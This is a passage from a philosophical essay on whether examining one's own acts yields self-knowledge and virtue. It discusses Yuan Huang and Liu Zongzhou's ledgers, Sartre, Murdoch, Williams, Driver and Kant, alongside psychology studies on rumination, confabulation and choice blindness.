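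Yuan thus agreed with Aristotle that the same deed can have a different worth in different people, which makes his ledger very hard to interpret. A man who gives rice to a hungry neighbour may record the points that evening, but whether he has earned them depends on whether he was thinking about points, and he keeps the ledger in order to collect them. Sjøstedt calls the system "fraught with paradoxes". The most promising solution is in Yuan's remarks on almsgiving, where he says that people have to force themselves to give at first, and that giving later becomes effortless and rids them of stinginess. On that view, keeping a ledger could be useful training even if the total didn't measure how good a person was.

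Liu Zongzhou (1578–1645) is often considered the last great philosopher of the Confucian revival that began under the Song dynasty. He wrote his manual of self-cultivation, the *Renpu* ("Manual for Man"), mainly in reply to Yuan. Sjøstedt explains that Liu thought Yuan's reliance on Buddhist ideas of retribution turned morality into a pursuit of profit. Liu removed merits from the record and kept only faults, because he feared that people who wrote down their good deeds would start to seek profit from them and would think that merits could cancel faults.

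Letting good acts cancel bad ones can bias a person's view of himself. A man who has bullied his wife and paid for a bridge may end the month with a favourable total, which will help him forget the bullying. Emma did something like this without a ledger when she comforted herself with the thought of her father. Recording good acts can also change a person's motives, because someone who expects to record a kindness has a new reason to do it. Faults are safer to record, since hardly anyone commits one in order to write it down. Franklin's chart avoided both problems because it had no marks for good conduct.

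Liu also wanted to trace faults to their source. Pan (2004) explains in *Liu Tsung-chou (1578-1645) and His Reconstruction of Ming Neo-Confucianism* that Liu located this source in what he called the root of the will, the subtlest element of the mind. The *Renpu* sets out six tasks. The reader begins by experiencing himself in solitude, then learns to catch his tendencies as thoughts begin to stir. He only then moves on to his bearing, his relations with family and others, his conduct as a whole, and the reform of his faults. When a student complained that so much stillness neglected action, Liu replied that a tree has branches and leaves only if it has a root.

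Liu dealt with bad deeds through seated meditation. He called this, in Sjøstedt's translation, the "Method for Litigating Transgressions", so he, like Seneca, imagined the review as a trial. Afterwards the mind clears, and the meditator sees that his past faults arose from false conditions and were not part of his true nature. If a stray thought appears, he blows it away like a speck of dust.

Chen Shicheng 陳士誠 (2020), in *宋明儒論人之善惡*, an article on how Song and Ming Confucians explained good and evil, argues that Liu traced evil to a person's own choice rather than to desire. On this reading, a person first chooses to let go of his moral mind, and his desires contribute only after that. The root of evil is a kind of self-deception, in which he knows what he ought to do and deliberately does not do it. If Chen is right, someone who traces his fault back far enough will find another, inward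 act where a virtue ethicist would expect a lasting defect of character.

No one can learn what he is like overall from a list of his faults. A good man and a bad man who each kept one carefully would both record many faults, and the good man might record more because he noticed more. But Liu wanted people to stay alert to what they were doing wrong, not to form a balanced estimate of themselves. A record of faults could help keep them alert even if it gave them too low an opinion of themselves.

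Unlike Seneca, Ignatius and Franklin, Liu also gave other people a regular part in the process. He founded an association whose members had to supervise and correct one another. According to Pan, its rules named fifty kinds of misconduct under headings such as drunkenness and reckless talking, and they forbade members to go to the theatre or use nicknames. Serious offenders faced expulsion. Most of these offences are outward acts. Liu had to return to a list of deeds once he asked people to judge each other, because they could not see the root of another man's will.

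### The man who admits everything

Aristotle, Aquinas and Liu all assume that there is something behind a person's acts for him to find. Jean-Paul Sartre questions this in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), in a chapter on bad faith, his name for a kind of lying to oneself. His example is a homosexual man who feels intolerably guilty. The man admits his desires and everything he has done, but refuses to conclude that he is a homosexual. He always insists that his case is different, and explains his acts as a game, chance or bad luck, as something in the past, or as a search for a kind of beauty that women could not give him. A friend loses patience and demands only that he admit what he is. Sartre concludes that both of them are in bad faith.

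Sartre's talk of guilt and faults reflects the attitudes of his time, and sexual orientation is neither a virtue nor a vice. A clearer example of how acts bear on character would be a man who admits to forty lies but denies that he is a liar. He told one to spare his sister's feelings, another because his boss had frightened him, and a third when he was drunk. He has an explanation for each of the others too.

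On Sartre's view this man is partly right. He is not a liar in the way that a table is a table, because he can tell the truth tomorrow whatever he has said until now. But he mistakenly treats this freedom as proof that he is *not* a liar in the way that a table is not an inkwell, as if the forty lies had nothing to do with him. He could honestly say that he is a liar insofar as he has behaved like one, but that no pattern of behaviour can finally define him. The friend makes the opposite mistake of wanting him to have a fixed nature like an object's, perhaps because it would be reassuring to know what to expect of him. The man might also find a fixed nature reassuring, because nobody would then expect him to tell the truth.

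The example of the man who told forty lies is awkward for people who recommend examining acts one at a time. Butler's self-deceivers stay with generalities to avoid the particulars, but this man goes through the circumstances and reasons of every lie and finds an excuse for each in the circumstances. Several of these excuses may even be valid. But he never compares the lies and asks why, with such varied reasons, he always ends up lying. He seems to need some general judgement if his honesty about particulars is to teach him anything about himself.

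But the example also shows how a general judgement can go wrong. "I am a liar" is self-knowledge if he concludes it from the evidence, but not if it is a way of saying that he can't help lying.

An Aristotelian can say that calling the man dishonest describes how he is now disposed to act, feel and choose, and doesn't just summarize what he has done. Forty lies are strong evidence of that disposition, though they don't guarantee that he will lie again. Aristotle agrees that people are responsible for their characters, but he says in Nicomachean Ethics III.5 that an unjust man cannot become just merely by wishing it, any more than a sick man can wish himself well. If so, the man can infer from his forty lies that telling the truth tomorrow will probably be harder for him than for other people, and that he should prepare for it.

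Sartre may not need to disagree. Later in the book he discusses a hiker who gives in to tiredness and throws down his pack by the road. Sartre says the hiker could have gone on, but only by radically changing his whole way of relating to the world. Sartre would not call this way of relating to the world a trait, yet anyone who wanted to know whether the hiker would finish tomorrow's walk could use it in much the same way. So a person's acts, taken together, do seem to show something about him, as long as he treats them as evidence of what he is disposed to do and not as a verdict on him.

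### Whether virtue belongs to acts first

In his 2006 article "Virtuous Act, Virtuous Dispositions", the moral philosopher Thomas Hurka rejects the starting point of the virtue ethicists' argument, that virtue belongs primarily to lasting dispositions. He thinks words such as "brave" and "malicious" apply first to particular acts, desires and feelings, and that a disposition is virtuous only because it tends to produce virtuous ones. When we see someone kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it, we call the act vicious without first finding out whether he does it often. A committee that awards medals for bravery considers what the soldier did and why, without asking whether he would have done it in another battle.

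Hurka keeps the requirement of a good motive and drops that of a firm state. Beth's act still does not count as honest, because she was thinking about the manager. But Carol acted just as honestly as Dora. Dora is the more honest person only in that she can be relied on for more such acts and attitudes over the years.

If Hurka is right, to know a single act and its motive is already to know a virtue or a vice. Suppose Emma made her joke out of contempt for Miss Bates. Then she was contemptuous at that moment, and she can know this without deciding whether she is a contemptuous woman. The virtue ethicist can no longer object that she has learned only something superficial about herself. This strengthens the claim that knowing one's acts is valuable in itself, but not the claim that acts are evidence of lasting traits, because one contemptuous joke is no better a guide to Emma's traits than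 it was before.

An Aristotelian can accept much of what Hurka says about ordinary speech. Aristotle himself allows us to call an act just if it is the kind of thing a just person would do, so he can accept the committee's decision to award the medal. He denies only that the act shows the soldier to be a brave man. In the *Rhetoric* he says that we praise deeds as signs of character, and would praise even a man who had not done the deed if we were confident that he was the sort to do it.

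The more serious reply is that a motive is less self-contained than Hurka's examples suggest. Our reason for saying that Beth returned the money to impress the manager is that she would have kept it if he had gone to lunch. A claim about her motive is therefore partly a claim about what she would have done in other circumstances. Carol would have kept the money if her news had been bad. She may have returned it because it wasn't hers, or because she was in a generous mood and would have been just as happy to tip the cashier ten pounds of her own. If we have to ask about other circumstances to identify a motive, we are asking about dispositions, though perhaps only short-lived ones.

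Hurka can answer that a short-lived disposition is still not a trait. Someone who loved her husband for only a year still loved him during that year, and Carol may have cared about honesty for one afternoon. That seems right, and it is enough to defend his claim that a person can act well out of character. But Carol still has no quick way to find out whether she did. She cannot learn why she handed back the note just by replaying the scene at the till. She also has to ask what she would have done if the phone call that morning had gone the other way.

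## The case for attending to others instead of oneself

Carol has now spent much longer thinking about the ten-pound note than about the cashier, who would have had to account for the missing money. Some philosophers would tell her to stop examining herself and look carefully at somebody else instead. They think that scrutinising one's own acts or traits is a poor way to gain self-knowledge or virtue.

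### The mother-in-law looks again

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch makes the best-known case for attending to others instead of oneself in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). She argues that people who claim a detailed understanding of their own mental machinery are usually deluded, except about fairly simple matters. "Introspection reveals only the deep tissue of ambivalent motive," she writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*. She took this gloomy picture largely from Freud. She also thought that examining the machinery closely often strengthens its hold, and that people escape it by becoming absorbed in something outside themselves.

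Iris Murdoch calls escaping self-absorption "unselfing". In a passage that Philosophy Break reprints, she describes looking out of her window, anxious and resentful, perhaps brooding over damage to her prestige. She notices a hovering kestrel and for a moment is aware of nothing else. When she thinks again about what was bothering her, it seems less important. If she had examined her hurt vanity instead, she might have prolonged it.

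Watching the kestrel relieves Murdoch's vanity without teaching her anything about it. Her most famous example comes closer to self-knowledge. A mother-in-law, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, noisy and juvenile, though M always behaves beautifully towards her. Murdoch supposes that D is now abroad or dead, to keep outward conduct out of the story. M tells herself that she is old-fashioned and conventional, perhaps narrow-minded and snobbish, and certainly jealous. "Let me look again," she says. She thinks about D carefully and fairly until she sees her as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful.

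M does not examine her acts as Seneca did. Murdoch has made her behaviour faultless, so she has no rude remark to go over. The example begins with M criticising herself in several trait words and one emotion, none tied to a particular occasion. She considers particulars only when she looks again, and these are about D, such as D's accent and clothes. M's private judgement that D was vulgar would count as an act in Aquinas's broad sense, and she does revise it, but she does so by thinking about D.

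M may still learn something about herself by looking again at D. If a fairer look shows her that D was spontaneous, she has some evidence that jealousy or snobbery had coloured her first impression. If D had seemed just as tiresome the second time, M would have had less reason to blame her jealousy. This is a better test than asking herself "Am I a snob?" Christopher Mole (2006), in *Attention, Self and The Sovereignty of Good*, points out that some daughters-in-law really are noisy and juvenile, and that looking again is worth doing whatever the result.

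The test is also weak, because M has only her memories of D to look at, and she has just accused herself of snobbery, which gives her a motive to find D charming and so prove that she can be fair. Murdoch stipulates that M is not deluding herself, much as Austen decided that Emma's reflection would succeed.

### Whether looking inwards makes things worse

Mole finds a difficulty in the position of Murdoch, who holds that states of mind matter morally in themselves. A good person might have to tell a lie, but would not lie callously. Anyone who wants to act well therefore needs to know whether she is being callous, and apparently she can find out only by attending to herself. Yet Murdoch wants her to avoid self-attention even while she is still trying to become good. An expert tennis player can forget about her ball toss because she once practised it attentively, but Murdoch does not allow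 the moral beginner such practice.

To justify a ban on attending to oneself, Murdoch would need the premise that people deceive themselves *more* when they try to see themselves correctly. If people ought to see things accurately and the self is hard to see accurately, it follows only that seeing oneself accurately is a hard duty, as Mole observes. Kant also thought that people see themselves in a flattering light, and he concluded that self-knowledge was the first of their duties to themselves, as Emer O'Hagan explains in *Self-Knowledge and the Development of Virtue* (2017).

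She seems to believe this, but Mole doubts that she could know it. If she had learned it by introspection, the belief would discredit the evidence for it. Observing other people would not establish it either, because we cannot tell how deceived they would have been if they had never tried introspection.

Mole therefore attributes a different reason to Murdoch. On his reading, character traits are ways of attending to the world. Kindness starts with noticing what other people need, and "the impatient man is the first to look away." To find out whether an act was loving, a person should not search for a warm feeling but ask whether the act did the other person good, and whether she did it because she recognised that it would. This fits Box Hill well, since Emma learned how cruel her joke was only when Mr. Knightley told her how Miss Bates had taken it.

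The advice to attend to others fits less well when people are unsure of their motives. A man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday can see that his visits cheer her up and still not know whether he comes for her or for the house. Mole's account suggests that he could ask himself what he has noticed over the years. If he could draw the floor plan from memory but has no idea what his aunt worries about, he has some evidence that he comes for the house. But he would have learned this by asking a question about himself, even if the answer consists of facts about his aunt and her house. It seems more plausible to read Murdoch as warning against brooding self-attention than as forbidding all self-attention. Mole says that Samantha Vice defends a similar reading, although he rejects it himself.

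### The pleasure of being good

Murdoch's novel *The Nice and the Good* (1968) illustrates the problem through John Ducane, who has wanted since childhood to become a good man. The narrator remarks that he may have to imagine himself good to become good, but that doing so may also make improvement impossible, perhaps by making him complacent.

Bernard Williams examines a related failing in "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence" (1976). When a person refuses to do something terrible even though refusing will lead to a worse result, a utilitarian may accuse her of caring more about her own moral purity than about the victims. Williams replies that this accusation is about her motive and is often false. She can refuse because of what the act would do to someone, without thinking about her purity at all. She is morally self-indulgent only if concern for her own virtue has displaced her concern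 for the people her virtue is supposed to benefit.

Suppose two men each give up a Saturday to help a widowed neighbour clear her garage. At noon her son arrives unexpectedly and offers to finish the job. One man is pleased for her, since she has not seen her son since Easter. The other is disappointed because he had been enjoying his own generosity, and now someone else will do the generous thing. Both men behaved the same way until noon, so a record of the second man's actions up to then would have made his motives look better than they were.

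Williams's point is about motive, not accuracy. The second man might correctly describe himself as someone who gives up his Saturdays, but he was thinking about this description when he should have been thinking about the widow. The objection therefore has most force against self-examination during the act. Seneca waited until the lamp was out to examine himself, so he could in principle give the other man his full attention by day. The objection applies more to Ignatius's gesture of putting a hand to the breast in company, and to keeping a ledger if its owner remembers during the day that he will fill it in at bedtime.

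The objection also applies to some virtues more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) cites Williams's remark that a modest person does not act under the title of modesty. But a just person typically does think of herself as acting justly. A judge who asks "Is this fair?" is thinking about the case in front of her, while a dinner guest who asks "Is this modest?" seems to be thinking only about himself.

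### Whether a modest person can know her own worth

Modesty is the hardest case for the view that virtue and self-knowledge go together. "I am modest" sounds like a joke in a way that "I am compassionate" does not. Benjamin Franklin wrote that if he ever completely overcame his pride, he would probably be proud of his humility.

The philosopher Julia Driver offers the most radical explanation, that a modest person does not know how good she is. In a 1999 exchange in the journal *Ethics*, she defines modesty as a tendency to rate oneself somewhat too low, "even in spite of the available evidence". The underestimate can be slight, so a modest person may still think herself pretty good. But if she knows her true worth and plays it down, her modesty is false. Driver (2001), in *Uneasy Virtue*, uses modesty to argue against the Aristotelian tradition, which holds that a virtuous person sees things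 as they are. For her, a trait is a virtue if it generally has good effects, and people who slightly underrate themselves may well cause less envy than people who rate themselves accurately.

If Driver is right, at least one virtue, modesty, requires people to underrate themselves. A modest violinist could still rank her concerts correctly while underrating them all, but she could not correct the underrating without losing her modesty. She would therefore have to choose between virtue and full self-knowledge.

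G. F. Schueler raises the main objection to Driver's account. He imagines a physicist called Albert who is the third best in the world, believes he is the fifth best, and brags about it to his colleagues. Albert underestimates himself but is plainly not modest. Driver replied that Albert is modest, but that his modesty is not functioning normally. Scott Woodcock, who reviewed their exchange, finds this unconvincing, because Albert might have got his ranking wrong through careless arithmetic and otherwise be a complete braggart. He also thinks Driver cannot consistently dismiss false modesty, because if modesty is a virtue due to its good social effects, undetected false modesty should be a virtue too.

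Albert shows that underestimating oneself is not enough for modesty, but it could still be necessary, since a modest person might have to both underrate herself and refrain from bragging. Other philosophers deny that it is necessary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of their proposals. Owen Flanagan thinks that a modest person need only avoid *over*estimating herself. Others think that she plays down her merits for the right reasons, or is reluctant to assess herself in terms of them. These accounts seem closer to ordinary usage, since we would not stop calling a surgeon modest if we learned that she knew her patients' survival rates.

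Driver's argument also counts less against examining one's acts than against describing one's traits. The violinist may undermine her modesty by telling herself that she is modest, or that she is the best player in the city, but she doesn't undermine it by remembering that she talked about her reviews all through dinner on Tuesday. Liu Zongzhou's record would suit a modest person because it had room only for faults.

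### What friends are for

Murdoch wants people to look at others and forget themselves, but Aristotle thinks that when a good person looks at a friend she also sees something of her own. In *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.9 he asks whether someone who is already happy needs friends, since she seems to have everything. He replies that happiness is an activity, and that a good person takes pleasure in observing good activity, especially when it is in some sense her own. But we can observe our neighbours and their actions better than ourselves and our own. She can therefore best enjoy watching the actions of a good friend, which are good and also in some sense hers, because the friend is what Aristotle calls "another self".

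Aristotle's remark about neighbours is only a step in an argument about happiness, and he offers no evidence for it. The *Magna Moralia*, a work in his tradition that many scholars think he did not write, turns it into an argument about self-knowledge. It argues that we cannot see what we are like from within ourselves, as is clear when we blame others for things we do without noticing. So just as we look in a mirror to see our face, we look at a friend to know ourselves.

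A friend's actions mirror my own character only so far as we are alike, and I cannot tell how alike we are if I do not know what I am like. A vain man could watch his honest friend for years and wrongly assume that he is just as honest. The comparison works better for faults, if the friend has them. A woman who winces when her friend interrupts a waiter may then remember doing the same thing last week, which she probably would not have remembered unprompted. Butler recommended judging one's own act as if someone else had done it, and she has just seen someone else do what she did.

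Friends can also report what they have seen. Aristotle says at the end of Book IX that good people improve by correcting one another. Franklin's Quaker friend corrected him, and Liu required the members of his association to correct one another. But friends have reasons to be kind or to overlook faults, and psychologists have compared their judgements with people's judgements of themselves to see which are more accurate. Hearing from a friend is also hardly an alternative to examining one's acts, because the person who interrupted the waiter still has to think about what the friend reports.

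### Knowing what gets in the way

O'Hagan accepts much of this criticism. She agrees that nobody becomes kind by aiming at kindness. In her example, someone at a party makes a cutting remark about your friend, and you soften it by joking about your own shortcomings. This is kind if you do it for your friend's sake, but if you do it to become a kind person, you lack the concern for her that kindness requires. O'Hagan also notes how differently we react to an acquaintance who announces that he is aiming for excellent physical condition and one who announces the same aim for his moral condition.

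But O'Hagan denies that this makes self-knowledge useless. A virtuous person acts for the right reasons, and people often have several reasons for doing the same thing. Suppose a woman has thoughtlessly broken a promise to a colleague who has some power over her. She should apologise because he deserves it, but apologising would also be prudent. The philosopher Robert Audi argues that she cannot make herself act on the better reason just by willing it. O'Hagan agrees, and adds that it is more useful for the woman to notice what tends to push the better reason out.

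O'Hagan describes the woman going to her colleague's office to apologize, in a hurry because she is leaving on a trip the next day. He barely looks up. She feels slighted, and the apology she meant as a sign of respect starts to become a way of smoothing things over, which may now seem all that he deserves. If she has learned from earlier occasions that she forgets what she owes people when she feels slighted or rushed, she has some chance of noticing this as it happens. Otherwise she will probably just think that he is being rude.

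This self-knowledge is about her, but its purpose is to return her attention to him. "When I feel slighted, I stop caring what I owe people" describes more than a single act on one afternoon, but much less than a general trait such as "I am disrespectful". She could hardly have learned it without comparing particular occasions.

O'Hagan admits that her argument depends on an empirical claim, that being aware of such tendencies gives people some control over them. She cites an experiment in which 63 per cent of people who were not in a hurry stopped to help a stranger who seemed ill, against 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. That supports her choice of hurry as an obstacle, but the experimenters did not test whether people who know about the effect can resist it. Her other evidence is more relevant. Gollwitzer and Schaal found less automatic gender stereotyping in people who had adopted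 the specific plan "Whenever I see Ina, I will ignore her gender" than in people told only to judge fairly. Moskowitz and Li found that people showed less racial stereotyping after thinking about a time they had failed to live up to their egalitarian values. This result is encouraging because recalling a particular failure is act-level self-examination. But the experimenters prompted the recall and measured its effects in the laboratory, and a person who does this alone for years may benefit less.

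Josep Corbí is less confident that noticing a fault is enough. He starts from a problem in Cassam's work on intellectual vices such as arrogance and closed-mindedness. A man may sincerely conclude from good evidence that he is closed-minded, yet go on dismissing his colleagues' ideas because the vice still affects how each idea strikes him. He knows about his closed-mindedness the way he might know about a colleague's. Corbí argues that if change requires insight, as Cassam suggests, then there must be a way to respond to evidence about oneself without this detachment.

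Corbí's model is a graceful dancer, who listens both to the music and to how her body responds, and lets the two shape her movements, while an unimaginative dancer applies rules to the music. Corbí thinks people can attend to their own reactions in a similar way, treating even the unwelcome ones as signs of some need rather than suppressing them. The closed-minded man would notice his irritation rising as a junior colleague speaks, and ask what he was afraid of losing. He can perhaps change the irritation by understanding it. An observer could work out that he was irritated, but could not change the irritation that way.

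Corbí is probably right that people often know their faults in a way that changes nothing. People commonly admit that they are impatient, for example, even as they interrupt someone. His positive claim, that engaged awareness changes people, is harder to judge because he treats a successful change as a criterion of having had the insight. By that criterion, someone who attends to himself closely and stays the same has not yet properly understood. This makes the claim nearly true by definition and leaves open how often anyone achieves such awareness. Corbí acknowledges that a vice can distort this kind of attention too, and that there is no safe route to self-knowledge.

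### Scruples and rumination

Ignatius knew from experience that constant self-examination can harm a person. After his conversion, he repeatedly confessed sins he had already confessed, found no relief, and was tempted to kill himself. His notes on scruples in the *Spiritual Exercises* describe a man who accidentally treads on two straws lying in the shape of a cross. Afterwards the man thinks that he has sinned, but also that he has not, and he cannot resolve the doubt. Ignatius believed that such doubts could be good for someone for a while, because they made him more careful, but that the devil would try to make a sensitive conscience even more sensitive.

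Clinicians now call the persistent form of this trouble scrupulosity and often treat it as a kind of obsessive-compulsive disorder. People who suffer from it examine particular acts all day, so reviewing acts does not guarantee a fair view of them. More checking may even make the doubt worse. In *Repeated Checking Causes Memory Distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt had healthy volunteers repeatedly check a simulated gas stove. The volunteers remembered the final check as accurately as a comparison group did, but less vividly and with less confidence. This result may not carry over to matters of conscience, but if it does, it would explain why a tenth review of the straws leaves the man no surer than the first.

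Rumination, which means going over one's troubles or failings repeatedly without getting anywhere, is more common. Psychologists used to be puzzled that people who reported paying a lot of attention to themselves seemed both to know themselves better and to be more distressed. Trapnell and Campbell (1999), in *Private Self-Consciousness and the Five-Factor Model of Personality*, argued that the standard questionnaire had mixed up two kinds of self-attention: rumination, which is driven by threat or loss and correlates with neuroticism, and reflection, which is driven by curiosity and correlates with openness to experience. They found the two largely unrelated.

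Later work suggests a less clear separation. In *Rumination Reconsidered* (2003), Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema reanalysed a questionnaire about how people respond to feeling low, which a large sample of adults had completed twice, a year apart. They separated brooding, such as asking why one always reacts this way, from reflection, a more deliberate attempt to understand one's feelings. People who did more of either were more depressed at the time. Over the following year, brooding predicted more depression and reflection predicted less. Reflection may be unpleasant while it lasts but help later, or people may reflect more when they already feel bad.

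Reflecting a lot also does not ensure that a person understands herself. When Grant and colleagues (2002) developed *The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale*, they found that people who kept diaries scored higher on self-reflection but lower on insight, meaning how clearly they felt they understood their own thoughts and feelings, than people who did not. This fits Murdoch's view, but people may start a diary because they are confused, and a deluded person might score high on insight, since the scale measures how well people think they understand themselves. These studies all measure distress or a sense of clarity, whereas Murdoch's claim was about truth, so none of them establishes the premise that Mole said she would need.

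One line of research bears on the choice between examining acts and examining traits. In *Processing Mode Causally Influences Emotional Reactivity*, Watkins, Moberly and Moulds (2008) trained some volunteers to think about emotional events abstractly, in terms of their causes and meaning, and others to think concretely about how each event unfolded. They then gave everyone a task designed to make them fail. The volunteers trained to think concretely were less upset by it. This brief experiment measured mood, not self-knowledge. Still, it suggests that Seneca, who asked what exactly he had said to the man and what he should say next time, might have slept worse if he had asked why he was so quarrelsome.

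## Whether people know what they did and why

In his nightly review, Seneca assumes that he can remember what he said to the man he reprimanded and that he knows why he said it. Anyone who recommends examining particular acts has to assume something similar. If people misremember their acts, or remember them but not why they did them, a nightly review will give them a more detailed picture of themselves but not a more accurate one.

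### Kant's hidden incentives

Immanuel Kant denied that people can be sure of their motives. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that experience cannot establish with complete certainty a single case in which someone did her duty purely because it was her duty. He adds that even "the most strenuous self-examination" never fully uncovers people's hidden motives.

Yet he also counted self-knowledge as the first duty to oneself, worded in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) as a command to "know (scrutinize, fathom) yourself". The command is about moral character rather than talents, so a person has to find out whether her heart is good or evil and whether her actions come from a pure source, which is apparently what the earlier book said she could never find out.

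Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, tries to reconcile the two claims by separating two obstacles. The first is that people cannot perceive their own character just by looking inwards, though they can still draw conclusions about it from what they do. The second is that they may mistake a selfish motive for a respectable one. Ware thinks this is the greater threat, because people have to interpret their own actions and would like the interpretation to be flattering. His example is Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, who spares a girl from scandal and feels certain that he has reformed. He realises that he acted from vanity and curiosity only when he looks at the portrait that shows the state of his soul.

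Most people have no such portrait. Kant suggests that they compare their conduct over time. Someone who believes she has reformed would look at her whole life, including the bad part, and ask how much her conduct has changed. This comparison is better evidence than one good deed or a feeling of being a new person, but she is still judging her own conduct.

Ware therefore adds Kant's theory of conscience. Kant thinks that I can be wrong about whether an act was my duty, but not about whether I put the question to myself and judged it. On Ware's reading, the evidence I bring before my conscience may be corrupt, but I am aware of whether I honestly tried to examine it. A person can then fulfil the duty to scrutinise herself, and know that she has done so, even if her motives stay partly hidden.

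That removes the contradiction, but it gives less help to someone who wants to know why she acted. She may know that she looked for her motive without knowing that she found it. Even the claim that she knows she looked seems too strong. Ware says that a person cannot miss that she made the assessment, and he treats how carefully she made it as secondary. But a man can remember thinking about his conduct and not notice that he stopped as soon as he reached a comfortable answer.

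Other interpreters question whether the conflict is so sharp. *Kant on moral self-opacity* argues that Kant never held that the grounds of our actions are unknowable. On this reading, acting from duty means acting in consciousness of the moral law, which would make no sense if people could never know what they were acting on. MacKenzie (2025) accepts that self-scrutiny may fail, but argues that the attempt still has moral value because it affirms a person's worth and commitment to being responsible. This argument gives people a reason to examine themselves, but it does not show that the results are reliable.

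Kant also asks for complete certainty that a motive was pure, and people can usually manage with less. Emma does not need to know that her visit to Miss Bates was entirely free of vanity, but it would help her to know whether she made the joke out of contempt or boredom. Ware notes, too, that Kant worries about the good motives people claim and does not think their bad ones are hidden from them. If Kant is right, Emma could trust an unflattering answer more than a flattering one, though the man who worried about treading on two straws shows that unflattering answers can also be wrong. Kant offers no evidence about how often people get ordinary motives wrong, and psychologists began to collect it systematically only much later.

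### Stockings, faces and moral opinions

The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 article "Telling more than we can know". The philosopher Santiago Mejia-Rivas describes one of its experiments in *Ethical Development and the Varieties of Self-Knowledge* (2016). Shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out on a table. The pairs were identical, but most shoppers preferred those on the right and explained their choice by the knit, sheerness or elasticity. When the experimenters asked whether position had influenced them, all but one said no.

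Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour little better than an outsider who guesses from public facts. Wilson later suggested that this happens because a person asked for her reasons may mention whatever is on her mind, whatever is easiest to put into words, or a common theory about why people do such things. Such answers are confabulations rather than lies. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people have no privileged access to many of the influences on their own choices.

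The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but it can't show that any particular shopper gave a false explanation, since some might have picked the same pair wherever it lay. Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid this problem by asking people to explain a choice they did not make.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these, in which participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps when they happened, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants explained their choice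 by features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been their reasons for choosing the other one.

Few people have much at stake in a choice between two photographs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same idea with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters had lightly glued a slip of paper over some of the statements. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so a person who had strongly opposed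 surveillance now appeared to support it strongly.

The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the experimenters had reversed. Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and just under half of the reversed issues. They detected fewer than half of the reversals overall, even when the experimenters counted people who said at the end that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

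Weak opinions do not fully explain these results. People noticed more reversals when they had given more extreme ratings, but they still missed nearly a third when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest. Politically active people did better with current issues than with general principles, perhaps because they had argued about the issues before.

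Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, though many questions about it remain open. One is what it implies about everyday explanations. The experiments prove that people can sincerely give reasons that did not produce their choice, and that they often can't tell when they are doing so, but not that people also invent reasons when nobody has swapped anything. A woman who rated surveillance at 2 because she distrusts the police may give that as her reason if nobody changes her answer.

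The park experiment is also a warning to anyone who keeps a diary. Each participant had a record of her opinions, written in her own handwriting a few minutes earlier. She trusted it more than her memory and came up with reasons to fit the opinions recorded there.

### Whether this applies to deliberate acts

Mejia-Rivas thinks that Wilson concludes far too much from such experiments. His first complaint is that the stockings experiment was contrived. Shoppers normally choose between products that differ, and the differences presumably affect what they choose. Testing people's knowledge of their reasons with four identical pairs is like testing their colour vision in a dark room. One could make the same complaint about choice blindness experiments, since people's survey answers are not usually changed without their knowledge.

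He also argues that the shoppers may have known why they chose as they did, even if they were wrong about the stockings. Suppose the position of the last pair made a shopper believe that it was more elastic, and she chose it for that reason. Her explanation was then true, although she didn't know what had caused her belief. Mejia-Rivas makes the same argument about an experiment in which an attractive woman interviewed men on a frightening footbridge or, after they had crossed, on a park bench. Sixty-five per cent of the men on the bridge later telephoned her to ask for a date, compared with 30 per cent of those on the bench. Wilson thinks that the men on the bridge mistook some of their fear for attraction. But the danger may have made them really find her more attractive, in which case they knew why they were calling.

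This is a good reply about motives, because a person can know her motive without knowing what caused it. It is less reassuring for a person who wants to know her own character. An employer might reject an applicant because she thought his answers were vague, and think them vague because of his accent. She could truthfully write in her diary that she rejected him for his vague answers without learning what she most needed to know about herself, that his accent had affected her judgment. The reply also helps little with the photographs, because a participant who praised a feature of the rejected face was wrong about why she had chosen the other one.

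Mejia-Rivas makes a stronger case about deliberate acts. If he gets up to fetch a glass of water, an observer who knows his habits may guess that he wants breakfast, and the easiest way to find out is to ask him. He cites research in which people predicted their own behaviour better than observers did. Wilson came to accept part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, he wrote in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when the conscious self produced them, and that he and Nisbett had been wrong about such cases.

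A person who thought before she acted can remember her deliberation, while the shoppers had none to remember. If a woman spent an hour deciding whether to report a colleague and listed the considerations on each side, she has good evidence about which considerations she had in mind, but weaker evidence about which of them settled the decision. She may have listed "patients could get hurt" and also wanted the colleague's job, and she can't tell from even a clear memory of that hour whether she would have reported him if she had not wanted it. Emma's joke is harder still to explain, because she made it without deliberating.

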